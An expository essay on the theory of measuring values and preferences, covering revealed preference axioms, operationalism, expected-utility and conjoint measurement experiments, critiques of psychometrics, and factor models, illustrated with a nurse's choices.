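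Samuelson's original axiom rules out such reversals between two bundles, but choices can also be inconsistent across three or more. Suppose a shopper buys one cheese a week. In week one, Brie costs $10, Cheddar $8 and Stilton $12, and the shopper buys the Brie. In week two, Brie costs $12, Cheddar $10 and Stilton $8, and the shopper buys the Cheddar. In week three, Brie costs $8, Cheddar $12 and Stilton $10, and the shopper buys the Stilton. No two of these purchases conflict, because each week the shopper could afford only one of the two rejected cheeses. But together they rank Brie above Cheddar, Cheddar above Stilton and Stilton above Brie.

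The generalised axiom of revealed preference covers chains of any length. Write x<sub>t</sub> for the bundle bought on occasion t, p<sub>t</sub> for the prices on that occasion, and p<sub>t</sub>·x for what a bundle x would have cost at those prices. Then x<sub>t</sub> is directly revealed preferred to x<sub>s</sub> if p<sub>t</sub>·x<sub>s</sub> ≤ p<sub>t</sub>·x<sub>t</sub>, meaning that the shopper could have afforded x<sub>s</sub> when buying x<sub>t</sub>. The axiom is:

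if a chain of direct revealed preferences leads from x<sub>t</sub> to x<sub>s</sub>, then p<sub>s</sub>·x<sub>t</sub> ≥ p<sub>s</sub>·x<sub>s</sub>.

In words, if a shopper's purchases rank one bundle at least as high as another, the first must not have been cheaper than the second when the shopper bought the second. The cheese example breaks this rule. A chain leads from Brie to Stilton, but Brie was $2 cheaper in the week the shopper bought Stilton.

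In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that this kind of consistency is all that is needed. For any finite list of purchases, a utility function on which more is better fits them all if and only if they satisfy the axiom. Either condition holds exactly when we can find a number U<sub>t</sub> and a positive number λ<sub>t</sub> for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases,

U<sub>s</sub> ≤ U<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub>(p<sub>t</sub>·x<sub>s</sub> − p<sub>t</sub>·x<sub>t</sub>).

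Here U<sub>t</sub> is the utility of purchase t, and λ<sub>t</sub> is roughly what one more dollar was worth to the shopper at the time. The inequality limits how much better one bundle can be than another, given the difference in cost. No numbers satisfy it for the contradictory shopper, because (4, 2) would have to be worse than (2, 4) by at least two dollars' worth of utility, and (2, 4) worse than (4, 2) by at least two dollars' worth.

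Now suppose the shopper buys (8, 1) in the first week and (1, 8) in the second, mostly choosing whatever is cheap. Each purchase costs $10, but the other bundle would have cost $17 that week, so the shopper never chose one bundle when the other was affordable. Afriat's proof also shows how to build a utility function. If both U's are 0 and both λ's are 1, the utility of a bundle of b loaves and m litres is the smaller of b + 2m and 2b + m, after dropping a constant of −10. Both purchases then have a utility of 10, and nothing else the shopper could have afforded in either week has a higher utility.

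This function gives the two bundles equal values, but only because we chose those numbers. We could set U for either bundle five units above the other and still satisfy the inequalities. The receipts show that the shopper was consistent, but not which bundle the shopper prefers.

Passing the test is therefore a modest but real achievement, because the shopper could have failed. The possibility of failure gives revealed preference an advantage over many claims about values. Experiments are needed to find out whether actual people pass. But a consistent shopper reveals at most a ranking of bundles. Someone who buys whatever is cheap may value thrift, be saving for a child's education, or not care much about the difference between bread and milk.

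### Whether two procedures can measure one value

If a procedure defines a concept, two procedures define two concepts. Bridgman accepted this for tapes and light beams. In 1928 the philosopher L. J. Russell extended the reasoning, arguing that if measuring with a tape and measuring by triangulation give different concepts of length, then so do measuring with two different rulers, or with the same ruler on two different days. Green, in *Operationism again*, considers this result decisive. Matching readings don't show that two procedures measure the same thing if there is nothing to measure apart from the procedures. For example, a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure round the belly may both read 37.

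The objection is more damaging for values than for lengths. A researcher with the nurse's taxi fares and safety questionnaire answers could not average the two, or even say that they conflict. Since a value is supposed to guide people across many situations, a separate concept for every situation would leave no values to study. The philosopher Carl Hempel made a similar complaint about physics. He thought Bridgman's caution would multiply concepts endlessly and defeat the aim of a simple, unified account.

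Chang answers with the case of Josiah Wedgwood, the eighteenth-century potter. Wedgwood's kilns were hot enough to boil mercury and melt glass, so he measured their heat by how much pieces of clay shrank. His scale began above the point where mercury thermometers failed, but everyone still took him to be measuring temperature. They had grounds for this that required no thermometer, because an ordinary object heated for long enough reaches the range of the clay scale and cools back out of it when left in cold air.

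People could even use such rough knowledge to correct the instrument. The chemist John Daniell pointed out that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red, so Wedgwood's figures had to be wrong in implying that its melting point was four and a half times as high as red heat. Chang concludes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that many of the operations that give a concept its meaning are not measurements. He recommends operationalism as a way to extend concepts safely and make theories more testable, but drops the doctrine that a concept's whole meaning lies in how it is measured.

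We could connect the nurse's taxi fares and questionnaire answers in the same way. If someone attacks a member of staff near the hospital, the nurse should become willing to pay more for the taxi and rate safety as more important. If the hospital then lights the path and posts a guard, both the fare she would pay and her safety rating should fall. If the two measures did rise and fall together under such changes, that would be a good reason to pool them, and a much better one than a single chance agreement.

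Clarke's version of revealed preference avoids the problem differently, because it defines a preference by what a person would choose across many circumstances, including ones that never arise. Clarke imagines researchers who spend a year offering twenty people various combinations of Coke and Pepsi and find that a single number describes each person's choices. They then find that the skin's electrical response to a sip of Coke predicts this number, so they can estimate it cheaply for a thousand people. The skin measurement and the year of choices are different procedures that provide evidence about the same pattern of choice.

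Both replies work, but they make the taxi fare only evidence of something wider. The researcher then has to infer the wider thing, and the fare may be poor evidence of it. Green thinks taking several measures of a variable is good practice, but he objects that a strict operationalist cannot say what they are all measures of.

### The guest and the last apple

The economist Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket, but would take an apple if there were two. The guest's choice between an apple and nothing therefore depends on whether there is a second apple, even though the guest would not take the second one.

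This guest, who likes apples and also values good manners, is not irrational. Yet a simple method of inferring preferences from behaviour fails on choices like these. On Clarke's definition, a person weakly prefers one thing to another if they would choose it in some circumstance where the other is available. The guest therefore weakly prefers taking the apple to taking nothing, and taking nothing to taking the apple, and so counts as indifferent between them, which is plainly wrong.

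Defenders of revealed preference reply that the options were badly described. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) discusses a person who drinks coffee one day but tea the next, because they have an important meeting and coffee would make them nervous. Preferences in decision theory are about finely described options, such as coffee on a day without a meeting, so this person need not be inconsistent. Likewise, "the last apple" and "an apple when another is left" are different options, so the guest has never reversed a choice between the same two things.

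But we can remove a violation by describing the goods more finely. The shopper who bought (2, 4) and then (4, 2) was buying more of whichever good was more expensive, perhaps to impress the neighbours. If we count milk at $2 and milk at $1 as different goods, the two purchases no longer contradict each other. If we count every good on every occasion as different, no purchases can violate the axiom, so passing the test is not evidence of consistent preferences.

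Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must consider what people believe about their options, but maintains that they can still ignore motives. According to Beck, Thoma requires the description of an option to fit the person's beliefs and to include any perceived feature if the person would choose differently were they to think it absent. Beck objects that these are exactly the features to which the person's motives respond, so Thoma's rule takes motives into account after all.

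A researcher can at least test a particular redescription. If the guest leaves the last apple out of good manners, they should also leave the last biscuit, but happily take the last apple when alone in the kitchen. Successful predictions like these would justify the redescription in a way that merely removing a contradiction would not. But the source of these predictions is a problem for a strict operationalist, because the guest's choices at dinner don't by themselves suggest testing biscuits or an empty kitchen. We think of those tests because we have already guessed that the guest values good manners.

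### Choosing what one does not value

If duty is defined as the number of shifts a nurse covers for sick colleagues, it makes no sense to ask whether that number is a good measure of duty. The philosopher Donald Gillies made the general point that operational definitions make every measurement automatically valid. It also follows that the nurse cannot be mistaken about valuing duty. By this definition, a nurse who covers shifts out of habit, and realises years later that they never cared about duty, was dutiful all along.

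Bridgman retreated from the strict view, admitting by 1938 that calling concepts synonymous with operations was "obviously going too far" when taken out of context. By the 1950s, many psychologists were using operational definitions as provisional tools and asking how well each one fitted the rest of the concept's meaning. Unlike the strict view, this approach allows a measure to be wrong. For example, a count of covered shifts is a bad measure of duty if the nurses who score highest also neglect their patients.

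Clarke's bolder defence is that economists who say someone prefers lobster to steak are using shorthand for a claim about what the person would choose. Similarly, a blue line on a transport map can stand for a motorway even though motorways are not blue. If a psychologist then shows that the person secretly longs for steak, the economist's claim may still be true, because it is only about what the person would choose.

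Thoma sees a practical advantage in treating preferences as patterns of choice. Economists can then study people's choices without first settling whether they came from habit, impulse, obligation or careful calculation. They can also study rats and pigeons, to which researchers have fruitfully applied decision theory even though the animals' psychology presumably differs from ours.

Critics reply that such preferences explain nothing. Saying that a diner chose the vegetarian dish because they preferred it would only mean that they chose it because they chose it. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, argues that such preferences can still explain behaviour well when many different underlying processes could produce it. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, instead treat preferences as real but unobserved, like electrons.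 Beck adds that this approach is no less general, because a researcher can say what a mental state does without saying how the brain produces it.

Beck also shows why the difference matters for prediction. Suppose we observe Thoma's coffee drinker only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits the record perfectly, but wrongly predicts coffee for the next important meeting. Clarke can say that the definition covers hypothetical choices, including those on meeting days. But then no record of actual choices contains the whole preference, and the economist has to infer the rest.

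The shorthand is defensible in economics largely because economists often want to know only what people will buy. Clarke describes a man, Adam, who compulsively buys kitchenware though he would much rather rent films. He has no use for the kitchenware and gets no pleasure from it. A model that assigns Adam a strong preference for kitchenware may predict his spending well, and a shop or a tax office could reasonably rely on it. Clarke accepts that the model misdescribes Adam's psychology and advises economists to reject it when they want to describe psychology. Anyone asking what Adam values would have to reject it too.

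## Values as quantities whose scale must be earned by passing tests

Even perfectly consistent choices reveal only a ranking. Suppose a hospital learns that a nurse ranks duty above pay and pay above quiet. It still can't tell whether higher pay and a quieter ward together would outweigh duty, because that depends on how far apart the three values are. Scores of 4, 3 and 2 fit the ranking, and so do 100, 3 and 2, but pay and quiet together outweigh duty only with the first set.

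According to the representational theory of measurement, a researcher may use numbers for such distances only if the person's behaviour has the structure that the numbers are meant to represent. Length is the standard example. We can compare two rods by laying them side by side, and we can join them end to end. Joining works like adding, since a longer rod is still longer after we attach equal pieces to both. We can therefore number the rods so that longer rods get higher numbers and joined rods get the sum of their separate numbers. We are free to choose only the unit, so length has a ratio scale.

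A representation theorem starts from conditions on what people can observe, proves that suitable numbers exist whenever those conditions hold, and states how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers. In *Basic Measurement Theory* (1963), Suppes and the psychologist Joseph Zinnes made finding such proofs the first fundamental problem in analysing any measurement procedure.

The simplest case is a ranking, which *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry* (Rizza, 2025) uses as an illustration. The first item can have any number, and each further item gets a number above, below or between the others, depending on where the person ranks it. This works as long as the comparisons never form a cycle. It fails for the shopper whose cheese purchases did form one, because Brie would need a higher number than itself. When it works, any other numbers in the same order represent the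 ranking equally well, so the scale is only ordinal.

A stronger scale for values needs an operation equivalent to laying rods end to end when measuring length, because values such as duty and quiet can't be physically joined. Researchers have mainly tried two substitutes, gambles and trade-offs.

### Gambles as a measuring rod

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proposed gambles in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Textbooks now usually state their axioms as four conditions on a person's preferences:

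- **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If the person likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some chance p such that a gamble giving A with chance p, and otherwise C, is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a gamble that gives A with some chance and otherwise C is better than the same gamble with B in place of A.

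Moscati explains that this requires people to understand even awkward probabilities such as 16.67 per cent, take them at face value, and get neither pleasure nor discomfort from gambling itself.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets the axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility. There is a utility function u for which a gamble giving A with chance p and otherwise C has the utility

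p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C),

and the person always prefers the gamble with the higher figure. The function is fixed except for its zero and its unit. If u fits the person's choices, so does αu + β for any number β and any positive α, and nothing else does. This makes it an interval scale.

To simplify the proof, we give a very good outcome utility 1 and a very bad one utility 0. Continuity implies that every outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble on those two, and we take the chance of the good outcome in that gamble as the utility of the outcome in between. Independence then lets us replace any outcome inside a larger gamble with its equivalent gamble. Any gamble, however complicated, therefore reduces to a single chance of the good outcome, which is its expected utility.

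Moscati gives an example. A person is indifferent between $600 for certain and a gamble that pays $500 with a chance of 0.4 and $1,000 with a chance of 0.6. We may choose two points of the scale freely, so let u($500) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1. Then

u($600) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

This is not yet a test, because any other chance would also have given us a number. Suppose the same person is also indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a gamble that pays $10,000 with a chance of 0.2 and otherwise $500. Then 1 = 0.2 × u($10,000) + 0.8 × 0, so u($10,000) = 5. A gamble that pays $10,000 with a chance of 0.12 and otherwise $500 therefore has an expected utility of 0.12 × 5 = 0.6. This is also the utility of $600, so the person should be indifferent between this gamble and $600 for certain.

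We can reach the same prediction without utilities. The original gamble gave a 0.6 chance of $1,000, and the person considers $1,000 exactly as good as a 0.2 chance of $10,000. Replacing the $1,000 with that chance gives a 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 chance of $10,000. If the person clearly prefers the $600 to this new gamble, no utility function fits all three answers and the measurement has failed. Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage suggested this kind of check in 1948.

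If the person passes, we can compare differences in value. The step from $500 to $600 is worth 0.6 and the step from $600 to $1,000 is worth 0.4, so the first $100 counts for one and a half times as much as the next $400. As with temperatures, though, we can't say that $600 is worth 60 per cent as much as $1,000.

### Poker dice and nonsense syllables

The statistician Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, a doctoral student in psychology, tried this at Harvard in 1949 with ten undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen, who each got a dollar per session to gamble with. The experimenters showed the players a poker hand, such as 66431, and told them the odds of beating it with a roll of five dice. Players who accepted the bet won a stated sum if they beat the hand and lost 5 cents if they didn't.

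Few people say that they are indifferent, so Mosteller and Nogee used Thurstone's idea that judgements fluctuate. They kept the odds fixed, varied the prize, and counted a player as indifferent at the prize for which the player took the bet half the time. With u(0) = 0 and u(−5¢) = −1, that prize has a utility equal to the chance of losing divided by the chance of winning. For example, if the player had a one in six chance of beating a hand, that prize had a utility of 5.

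Mosteller and Nogee found seven points on each player's curve in this way, except for one student whose choices were too erratic. The students mostly avoided risk, while the guardsmen mostly sought it. The researchers then used the curves to predict choices about more complicated bets involving two hands at once. They admitted the predictions were not as good as they had hoped, but thought the general direction was right.

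Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, objected that Mosteller and Nogee's experiment did not establish an interval scale. If four outcomes have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the gap between the first two should equal the gap between the last two, and a person's choices should reflect this. Mosteller and Nogee had not systematically checked such equalities. They had also nearly always offered a choice between gambling and not gambling, so a player's enjoyment or dislike of gambling would distort the results. And they had assumed that players believed the stated odds, which avoided the problem of separating how much people value money from how likely they think each outcome is.

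Davidson and colleagues solved this last problem by finding an event that people thought exactly as likely as not. A coin wouldn't do, because in the pilot studies many people preferred to bet on heads. They had dice made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. All 19 students in the experiment were indifferent, to within a cent, about which syllable carried the better prize. With such a die the probabilities cancel. If a student is indifferent between "x if ZOJ, y if ZEJ" and "v if ZOJ, w if ZEJ", then

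u(x) + u(y) = u(v) + u(w).

The students had come to staple papers for a dollar an hour, but on arrival they learned they could gamble with two hours' wages instead. The experimenters assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4¢ and 1 to winning 6¢. They then looked for an amount c that made an even chance of 6¢ or c as good to a student as losing 4¢ for certain. The average of 1 and the utility of c must then be −1, so the utility of c is −3. Further comparisons gave an amount d with a utility of 3 and an amount f with a utility of −5.

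The measurement could fail at this point. The utilities in "6¢ or f" add up to 1 − 5 = −4, and those in "−4¢ or c" add up to −1 − 3 = −4, so the student should be indifferent between these two bets, despite never having compared them. After finding an amount g with a utility of 5, the experimenters made more checks of this kind. The table shows the results for one student who passed, next to the amounts for someone who values money at face value.

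| Utility | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money at face value | −24¢ | −14¢ | −4¢ | 6¢ | 16¢ | 26¢ |
| Student 1 | −18¢ to −15¢ | −11¢ to −10¢ | −4¢ | 6¢ | 11¢ to 12¢ | 14¢ to 18¢ |

For this student, losing an extra 6 or 7 cents mattered as much as the ten-cent difference between losing 4 and winning 6.

Fifteen of the 19 students passed, and 12 of the 15 did not value money at face value. Of the four who failed, two had not wanted to gamble, and two were very tense and commented on their own lack of system. The experimenters measured eight students again, a few days to several weeks later. Seven gave much the same answers, including three who gave exactly the same ones. Moscati, who draws on the team's 1957 book, reports that nine out of ten gave similar answers, rather than seven out of eight.

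The result is impressive, though the tests were more lenient than they sound. Some amounts were known only roughly. One student's f could have been anywhere between a loss of 18 cents and a loss of 7 cents, which made the later checks easy to pass. For a third of the students, the experimenters also adjusted c after the first check failed, reasoning that a taste or distaste for gambling had distorted it. They may well have been right, but allowing such adjustments made the tests easier to pass. The experimenters also knew, while making the offers, which answers would confirm the theory.

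Moscati points out that the team knew much about how people depart from expected utility and used this knowledge to prevent such departures. They avoided difficult odds, changed the dice after every throw, and postponed most payments until the end so that a run of luck would not affect later choices. Physicists shield their instruments in much the same way. But the experiment then shows that some people can behave like expected-utility maximisers under favourable conditions, which a hospital ward doesn't provide.

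The theorem's standard axioms apply to infinitely many gambles, but people can compare only finitely many. Davidson and Suppes, from the same group, proved a finite version in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* (1956). It uses a finite list of outcomes equally spaced in utility, and it yields an interval scale only if there are at least five outcomes, because fewer do not provide enough cross-checks.

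### Gramophone records and sailors

Cents are convenient prizes because everybody prefers more of them, and Davidson and colleagues had assumed this part of the ranking. Researchers can't assume a ranking for values. Davidson and Suppes used long-playing records as prizes in *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model* (1956), such as Monteverdi madrigals and Grofé's *Grand Canyon Suite*. Seven music students completed three sessions, each ending with a draw that decided which record they could keep.

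In each session, a student ranked six records by comparing them in pairs and then chose between bets on them. The ranking alone could not determine the choice in 35 pairs of bets. Each of these choices gave an inequality between sums of utilities, and it was rare for any set of utilities to satisfy all 35. Davidson and Suppes therefore allowed a margin of error, within which a student might choose either bet, and calculated the smallest margin that made the inequalities solvable. They admitted that some margin always works, so the method produces utilities whatever the student chooses. To test the utilities, they had to use predictions about new combinations of records in the last session.

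Those predictions were moderately good. Of 385 choices, the utilities predicted 133 correctly and 55 incorrectly, and gave no clear prediction for the rest. The students' rankings alone predicted 90 correctly and 46 incorrectly. The utilities were right in 71 per cent of the predictions they gave, compared with 66 per cent for the rankings, but their main advantage was that they gave more predictions.

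More seriously, only one of the seven students avoided circular rankings (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in all three sessions. For the others, even an ordinal scale was in doubt. Moscati thinks most of them probably found the records too similar. If so, inconsistency may be greatest where people care little about the difference, which would be reassuring. But a value scale is most useful for close decisions, since hardly anyone needs numbers to predict the easy ones.

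The margin of error also had an absurd consequence. Suppes and Walsh (1959), in *A Non-Linear Model for the Experimental Measurement of Utility*, show that it could allow someone to choose "win 45¢ or lose 50¢" over "win 50¢ or lose 45¢", even though the second bet is better whichever way the die falls. They replaced the margin with a ratio, so that a person might choose either bet only if the larger difference in utility was not too many times the smaller. They tested this on eight sailors from Moffett Field. When the ratio was ignored, the utilities predicted 306 choices correctly and 222 wrongly, compared with 257 and 191 for the plain money values. Suppes and Walsh report that the utilities did significantly better, mainly because of one sailor. But each method was right in about 58 per cent of the predictions it made, so measuring utility did little to improve accuracy.

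In 1961 Suppes himself called such studies "entirely too fragile" to support the claims people made about utility. He thought someone should measure utility in weighty decisions and expected operations researchers in government and industry to do so soon. According to Moscati, they did not, and economists lost interest in measuring utility by experiment during the 1960s. Davidson came to doubt the whole approach. Later experimenters collected much more evidence on whether people's choices are consistent.

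### Trade-offs and double cancellation

It's hard to offer a nurse a lottery with duty as the prize, so a method that doesn't need gambles is attractive. Adams and Fagot (1956), in *A Model of Riskless Choice*, asked people to imagine they were employers choosing between applicants for an executive job. The applicants differed only in intelligence and ability to handle people, with four levels of each, which gave 16 possible applicants and 120 pairs.

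If employers prefer more ability to less, 84 of the 120 choices are obvious, because one applicant is at least as good in both respects. In the other 36, one is more intelligent and the other is better with people. Adams and Fagot's hypothesis was that an employer's utility for an applicant is the sum of a utility for each trait:

U(intelligence, people) = U₁(intelligence) + U₂(people).

If this is true, some of the 36 choices will predict others.

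In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey turned this idea into a general theory, additive conjoint measurement. They proved that a ranking of combinations is enough for an interval scale of each component, with a common unit, if the ranking meets certain conditions. One condition is independence. If the nurse prefers a quiet ward to a busy one when there is no bonus, the nurse must also prefer it with a bonus of $30 on both. Another condition is double cancellation. Write (a, x) for a combination of a level a of one component with a level x of the other. Then:

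if (a, y) is at least as good as (b, x), and (b, z) is at least as good as (c, y), then (a, z) must be at least as good as (c, x).

To see why, we can write each combination as a sum. The two premises become f(a) + g(y) ≥ f(b) + g(x) and f(b) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(y). Adding them and cancelling f(b) and g(y) from both sides leaves f(a) + g(z) ≥ f(c) + g(x).

Suppose the nurse would rather work on a busy ward for a $30 bonus than on an ordinary ward for none. The first $30 is worth more than the step from busy to ordinary. Suppose the nurse would also rather work on a quiet ward for no bonus than on a busy ward for $60, so the step from busy to quiet is worth more than $60. The step from ordinary to quiet must then be worth more than the second $30, and the nurse should choose a quiet ward with $30 over an ordinary ward with $60. If the nurse chooses the ordinary ward instead, adding a number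 for pay to a number for quiet cannot represent the nurse's preferences, even if they rank every option without contradiction.

The test is valuable because it needs no gambles, probabilities or prior numbers. It also shows what a claim about distances between values means in terms of choices. Luce and Tukey's theorem requires more than these two conditions. For instance, every change in one component must have a matching change in the other, so the levels have to be fine enough, and they may not be in a short list of real choices. Rizza stresses that a finite set of data can pass the separate tests even when no numbers fit all of it, so the researcher has to check directly whether the whole set of inequalities has a solution.

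Components can also combine in ways other than simple addition. Rizza describes a theory of how well rats solve problems, in which hunger and reward add together and prior learning multiplies the total. Each rule for combining them has its own testable conditions. Values might combine similarly, for example if pay matters to a nurse only on wards the nurse considers safe.

Passing all the tests would not settle what the scale measures. Adams and Fagot point out that no theorem makes utilities inferred from gambles the same as utilities inferred from trade-offs. Someone who values every dollar equally but dislikes uncertainty could choose among gambles as if the first hundred dollars mattered most, yet show no such pattern when trading pay against quiet. Experiments are needed to find out whether the two scales agree.

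### Churchman and Ackoff's approximate measure

Managers who want to weigh objectives rarely have time for such tests. Churchman and Ackoff's 1954 procedure is much quicker. A person ranks some outcomes, assigns 1 to the top one and rough numbers to the others, and then compares single outcomes with combinations of the others. The person revises the numbers whenever a choice conflicts with them.

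Suppose the nurse ranks four things the hospital could provide: cover for patients at night (1.00), a pay bonus (0.60), a taxi home (0.30) and a parking space (0.20).

1. The nurse compares night cover with the other three together. Their numbers add up to 1.10, so the three should win. The nurse does choose them, and the numbers stand.
2. The nurse compares night cover with the bonus and the taxi. These add up to only 0.90, so night cover should win, but the nurse chooses the bonus and the taxi. The nurse therefore raises the bonus to 0.75, which brings the pair to 1.05.
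3. The nurse compares the bonus with the taxi and the parking space. The bonus should win by 0.75 to 0.50, and it does.

The final numbers are 1.00, 0.75, 0.30 and 0.20. They improve on the first guesses, in which the nurse underestimated the bonus relative to night cover. But they are very approximate, since 1.00, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.15 also fit all the answers. The answers show only that the bonus is worth less than night cover but more than half as much.

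The procedure also can't fail with four outcomes, because once the nurse has ranked them, some set of numbers will fit whatever answers the nurse gives to these questions. So a successful revision doesn't show that the nurse's values add up, which the procedure assumes. Thurstone made the same assumption about birthday presents, and it is doubtful for this list. A nurse who goes home by taxi has no use for a parking space, so the taxi alone may be as good as both together. Adding the values would then make the parking space worth nothing, although the nurse would rather have a parking space than get nothing.

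One remedy is to ask questions that the procedure leaves out. Since the nurse ranks night cover above the bonus and the taxi above the parking space, the nurse should choose night cover and the taxi together over the bonus and the parking space together. A few questions like this would be easy to add, and the nurse's choices could then contradict the numbers.

### Michell's charge against psychology

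In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), the psychologist Joel Michell argues that most of his profession has never asked whether the attributes it claims to measure are quantities. He separates the scientific task of showing that an attribute is a quantity from the instrumental task of constructing procedures to estimate how much of it there is. Michell thinks that psychologists who claim to measure something are committed to both tasks, but that they adopted Stevens's definition of measurement, which drew attention away from the scientific one. By that definition, a questionnaire that scores duty from 1 to 7 measures duty whether or not duty is a quantity.

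Michell's *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science* (2008) goes further and argues that psychometrics, the branch of psychology that constructs and analyses tests and questionnaires, is pathological. In Michell's sense, a field is pathological only if it neglects a hypothesis and something discourages people from noticing the neglect. He attributes this discouragement to the field's own ideology. Ignorance was not a good excuse, because the mathematician Otto Hölder had published axioms for quantity in 1901, three years before Charles Spearman's paper on general intelligence, from which psychometrics is often dated.

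The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing a book by Michell, agrees with much of this. Spearman treated a test score as the sum of a general ability and an ability specific to the subject. Conjoint measurement applies directly to such a theory and shows how it could be wrong, but Shalizi observes that psychologists have conspicuously not checked whether it is.

The charge applies to averaged questionnaire scores and to Churchman and Ackoff's procedure, but not to Davidson and colleagues, who tested for equal steps and reported the students who failed. Values may still be quantities even where the charge applies, but that has to be checked.

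Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh complained that Michell had overlooked item response models. In these models, the probability that a person agrees with a statement depends on how much of a trait the person has, and data can count against the models. Michell (2004) replied that the models' quantities come entirely from their weakest part, an assumption about how errors are distributed. Thurstone's distances, for example, depend on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. If judges never wavered, every proportion would be 0 or 100 per cent, and the data would give only a ranking.

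Michell is right about where the distances come from, but Thurstone's additive test can provide evidence against the assumption behind them. The test checks the bell curve and the quantity together, so either could be at fault if it fails. Even if it succeeds, a different curve with different distances might have done as well.

Some critics would not accept even a successful conjoint test. Under the classical theory of measurement, a fundamental quantity must allow physical addition, as length does. *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology* (2019) discusses Günter Trendler's paper "Conjoint measurement undone", which attacks the idea that ordering alone can replace addition. If the critics are right, the nurse's choices between bonuses and wards could never establish a scale on their own, however orderly they were.

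### Whether the representational theory is itself sound

Michell also rejects the representational theory, although its theorems supply the tests he wants psychologists to run. In *Representational measurement theory* (2020), he traces the theory to nineteenth-century mathematicians who wanted their subject to be independent of its applications. He thinks Stevens later used it to rubber-stamp psychology's ambition to count as a quantitative science.

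Michell's deeper objection is that the representational theory refutes itself. *History and Philosophy of Measurement* (Michell, 2004) defines measurement as estimating the ratio between a magnitude and a unit. If a corridor is 30 times as long as a metre rule, the number 30 is already there in the relation between the two lengths. The representational theory treats numbers as separate from the world they represent. But anything that passes its tests for a full quantity must already contain such ratios, so the numbers are part of what is measured and not separate from it.

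Rizza regards measurement as a way of encoding observations so that other people can recover them, and the code need not consist of numbers. On this view, it matters little whether the number 30 is in the corridor or only in our notation, as long as someone who hears "30 metres" can work out how the corridor's length compares with that of other things. *Representation in measurement* (2021) defends a similarly modest version of the theory, keeping it as a formal foundation but dropping its more ambitious claims.

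Another common complaint is that the theory describes poorly how scientists measure things. Baccelli replies in *Beyond the metrological viewpoint* (2020) that it was never meant to describe procedures. This seems right for the theorems about gambles and trade-offs, which state what a person's choices must be like for a scale to exist and leave experimenters to find usable dice. These conditions remain useful under Michell's realism, because a realist also needs evidence that the nurse's concern for duty comes in amounts that have ratios or distances.

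*Psychometrics versus Representational Theory of Measurement* proposes that the two approaches deal with different aspects of measurement and that a researcher can consistently accept both. A psychologist could find that a questionnaire identifies dutiful nurses quite reliably, while leaving open whether the difference in duty between two nurses can be twice the difference between one of them and a third.

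## Values as hidden traits behind many indicators

If duty is a latent variable, no single act can establish that a nurse has it. A nurse who covers for a sick colleague may just want the overtime or find it awkward to refuse. Psychometricians therefore combine several indicators. Influences other than duty, such as a missed bus or a misread question, mostly affect one indicator at a time, so they should partly cancel out.

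### Three noisy signs of duty

The factor model turns this idea into an equation. For each person and each indicator,

x = τ + λη + ε,

or in words, observed score = intercept + loading × trait + error. The intercept τ is the score we would expect from someone with an average amount of the trait η. The loading λ is how much the score rises with each unit of the trait. The error ε covers everything else that affects the score, and the model assumes that errors are unrelated to the trait and to each other.

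Suppose a researcher records how many shifts several hundred nurses cover, how often they stay late, and how strongly they agree with a statement about duty. To keep the arithmetic simple, we rescale the trait and every indicator to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The intercepts are then 0, and each loading is the correlation between an indicator and duty. Covered shifts correlate at 0.42 with late stays and at 0.35 with agreement, and late stays correlate at 0.30 with agreement. If the model is right, each of these figures is the product of two loadings:

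λ₁λ₂ = 0.42, λ₁λ₃ = 0.35, λ₂λ₃ = 0.30.

Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third gives λ₁² = 0.49. The loadings are therefore 0.7 for covered shifts, 0.6 for late stays and 0.5 for agreement. Under the model, these loadings measure how closely each indicator follows duty, which nobody has observed.

The sum of each nurse's three scores correlates with duty more strongly than any one score does. This total has a covariance with duty of 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.8 and a variance of 3 + 2 × (0.42 + 0.35 + 0.30) = 5.14, so its correlation with duty is 1.8/√5.14, or about 0.79. Seven more indicators with loadings of 0.6 would raise the correlation to about 0.92.

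These three correlations can't test the model, because three loadings can always be chosen to fit them exactly. A fourth indicator makes a test possible. If punctual paperwork correlates at 0.28 with covered shifts, its loading must be 0.4, so it should correlate at 0.24 with late stays and at 0.20 with agreement. If it correlates at 0.50 with late stays instead, a single trait with unrelated errors cannot explain the data. Perhaps nurses who stay late have more time for paperwork.

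Influences shared by several indicators are a more serious problem than noise. If covering shifts and staying late both bring overtime pay, a need for money will raise both scores. Adding more kinds of paid work to the list would then make the measure more precise, but it would be measuring a mixture of duty and financial need.

### Reliability and construct validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that does not come from random error. For the total in the example it is 1.8²/5.14, or 0.63, compared with 0.49 for covered shifts alone. Researchers can't calculate it this way without trusting the model, so they usually estimate it from how well the items agree, using Cronbach's alpha:

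α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances/variance of the total),

where k is the number of items. Here alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3/5.14), or 0.62. Another method is to test the same people twice and correlate the results.

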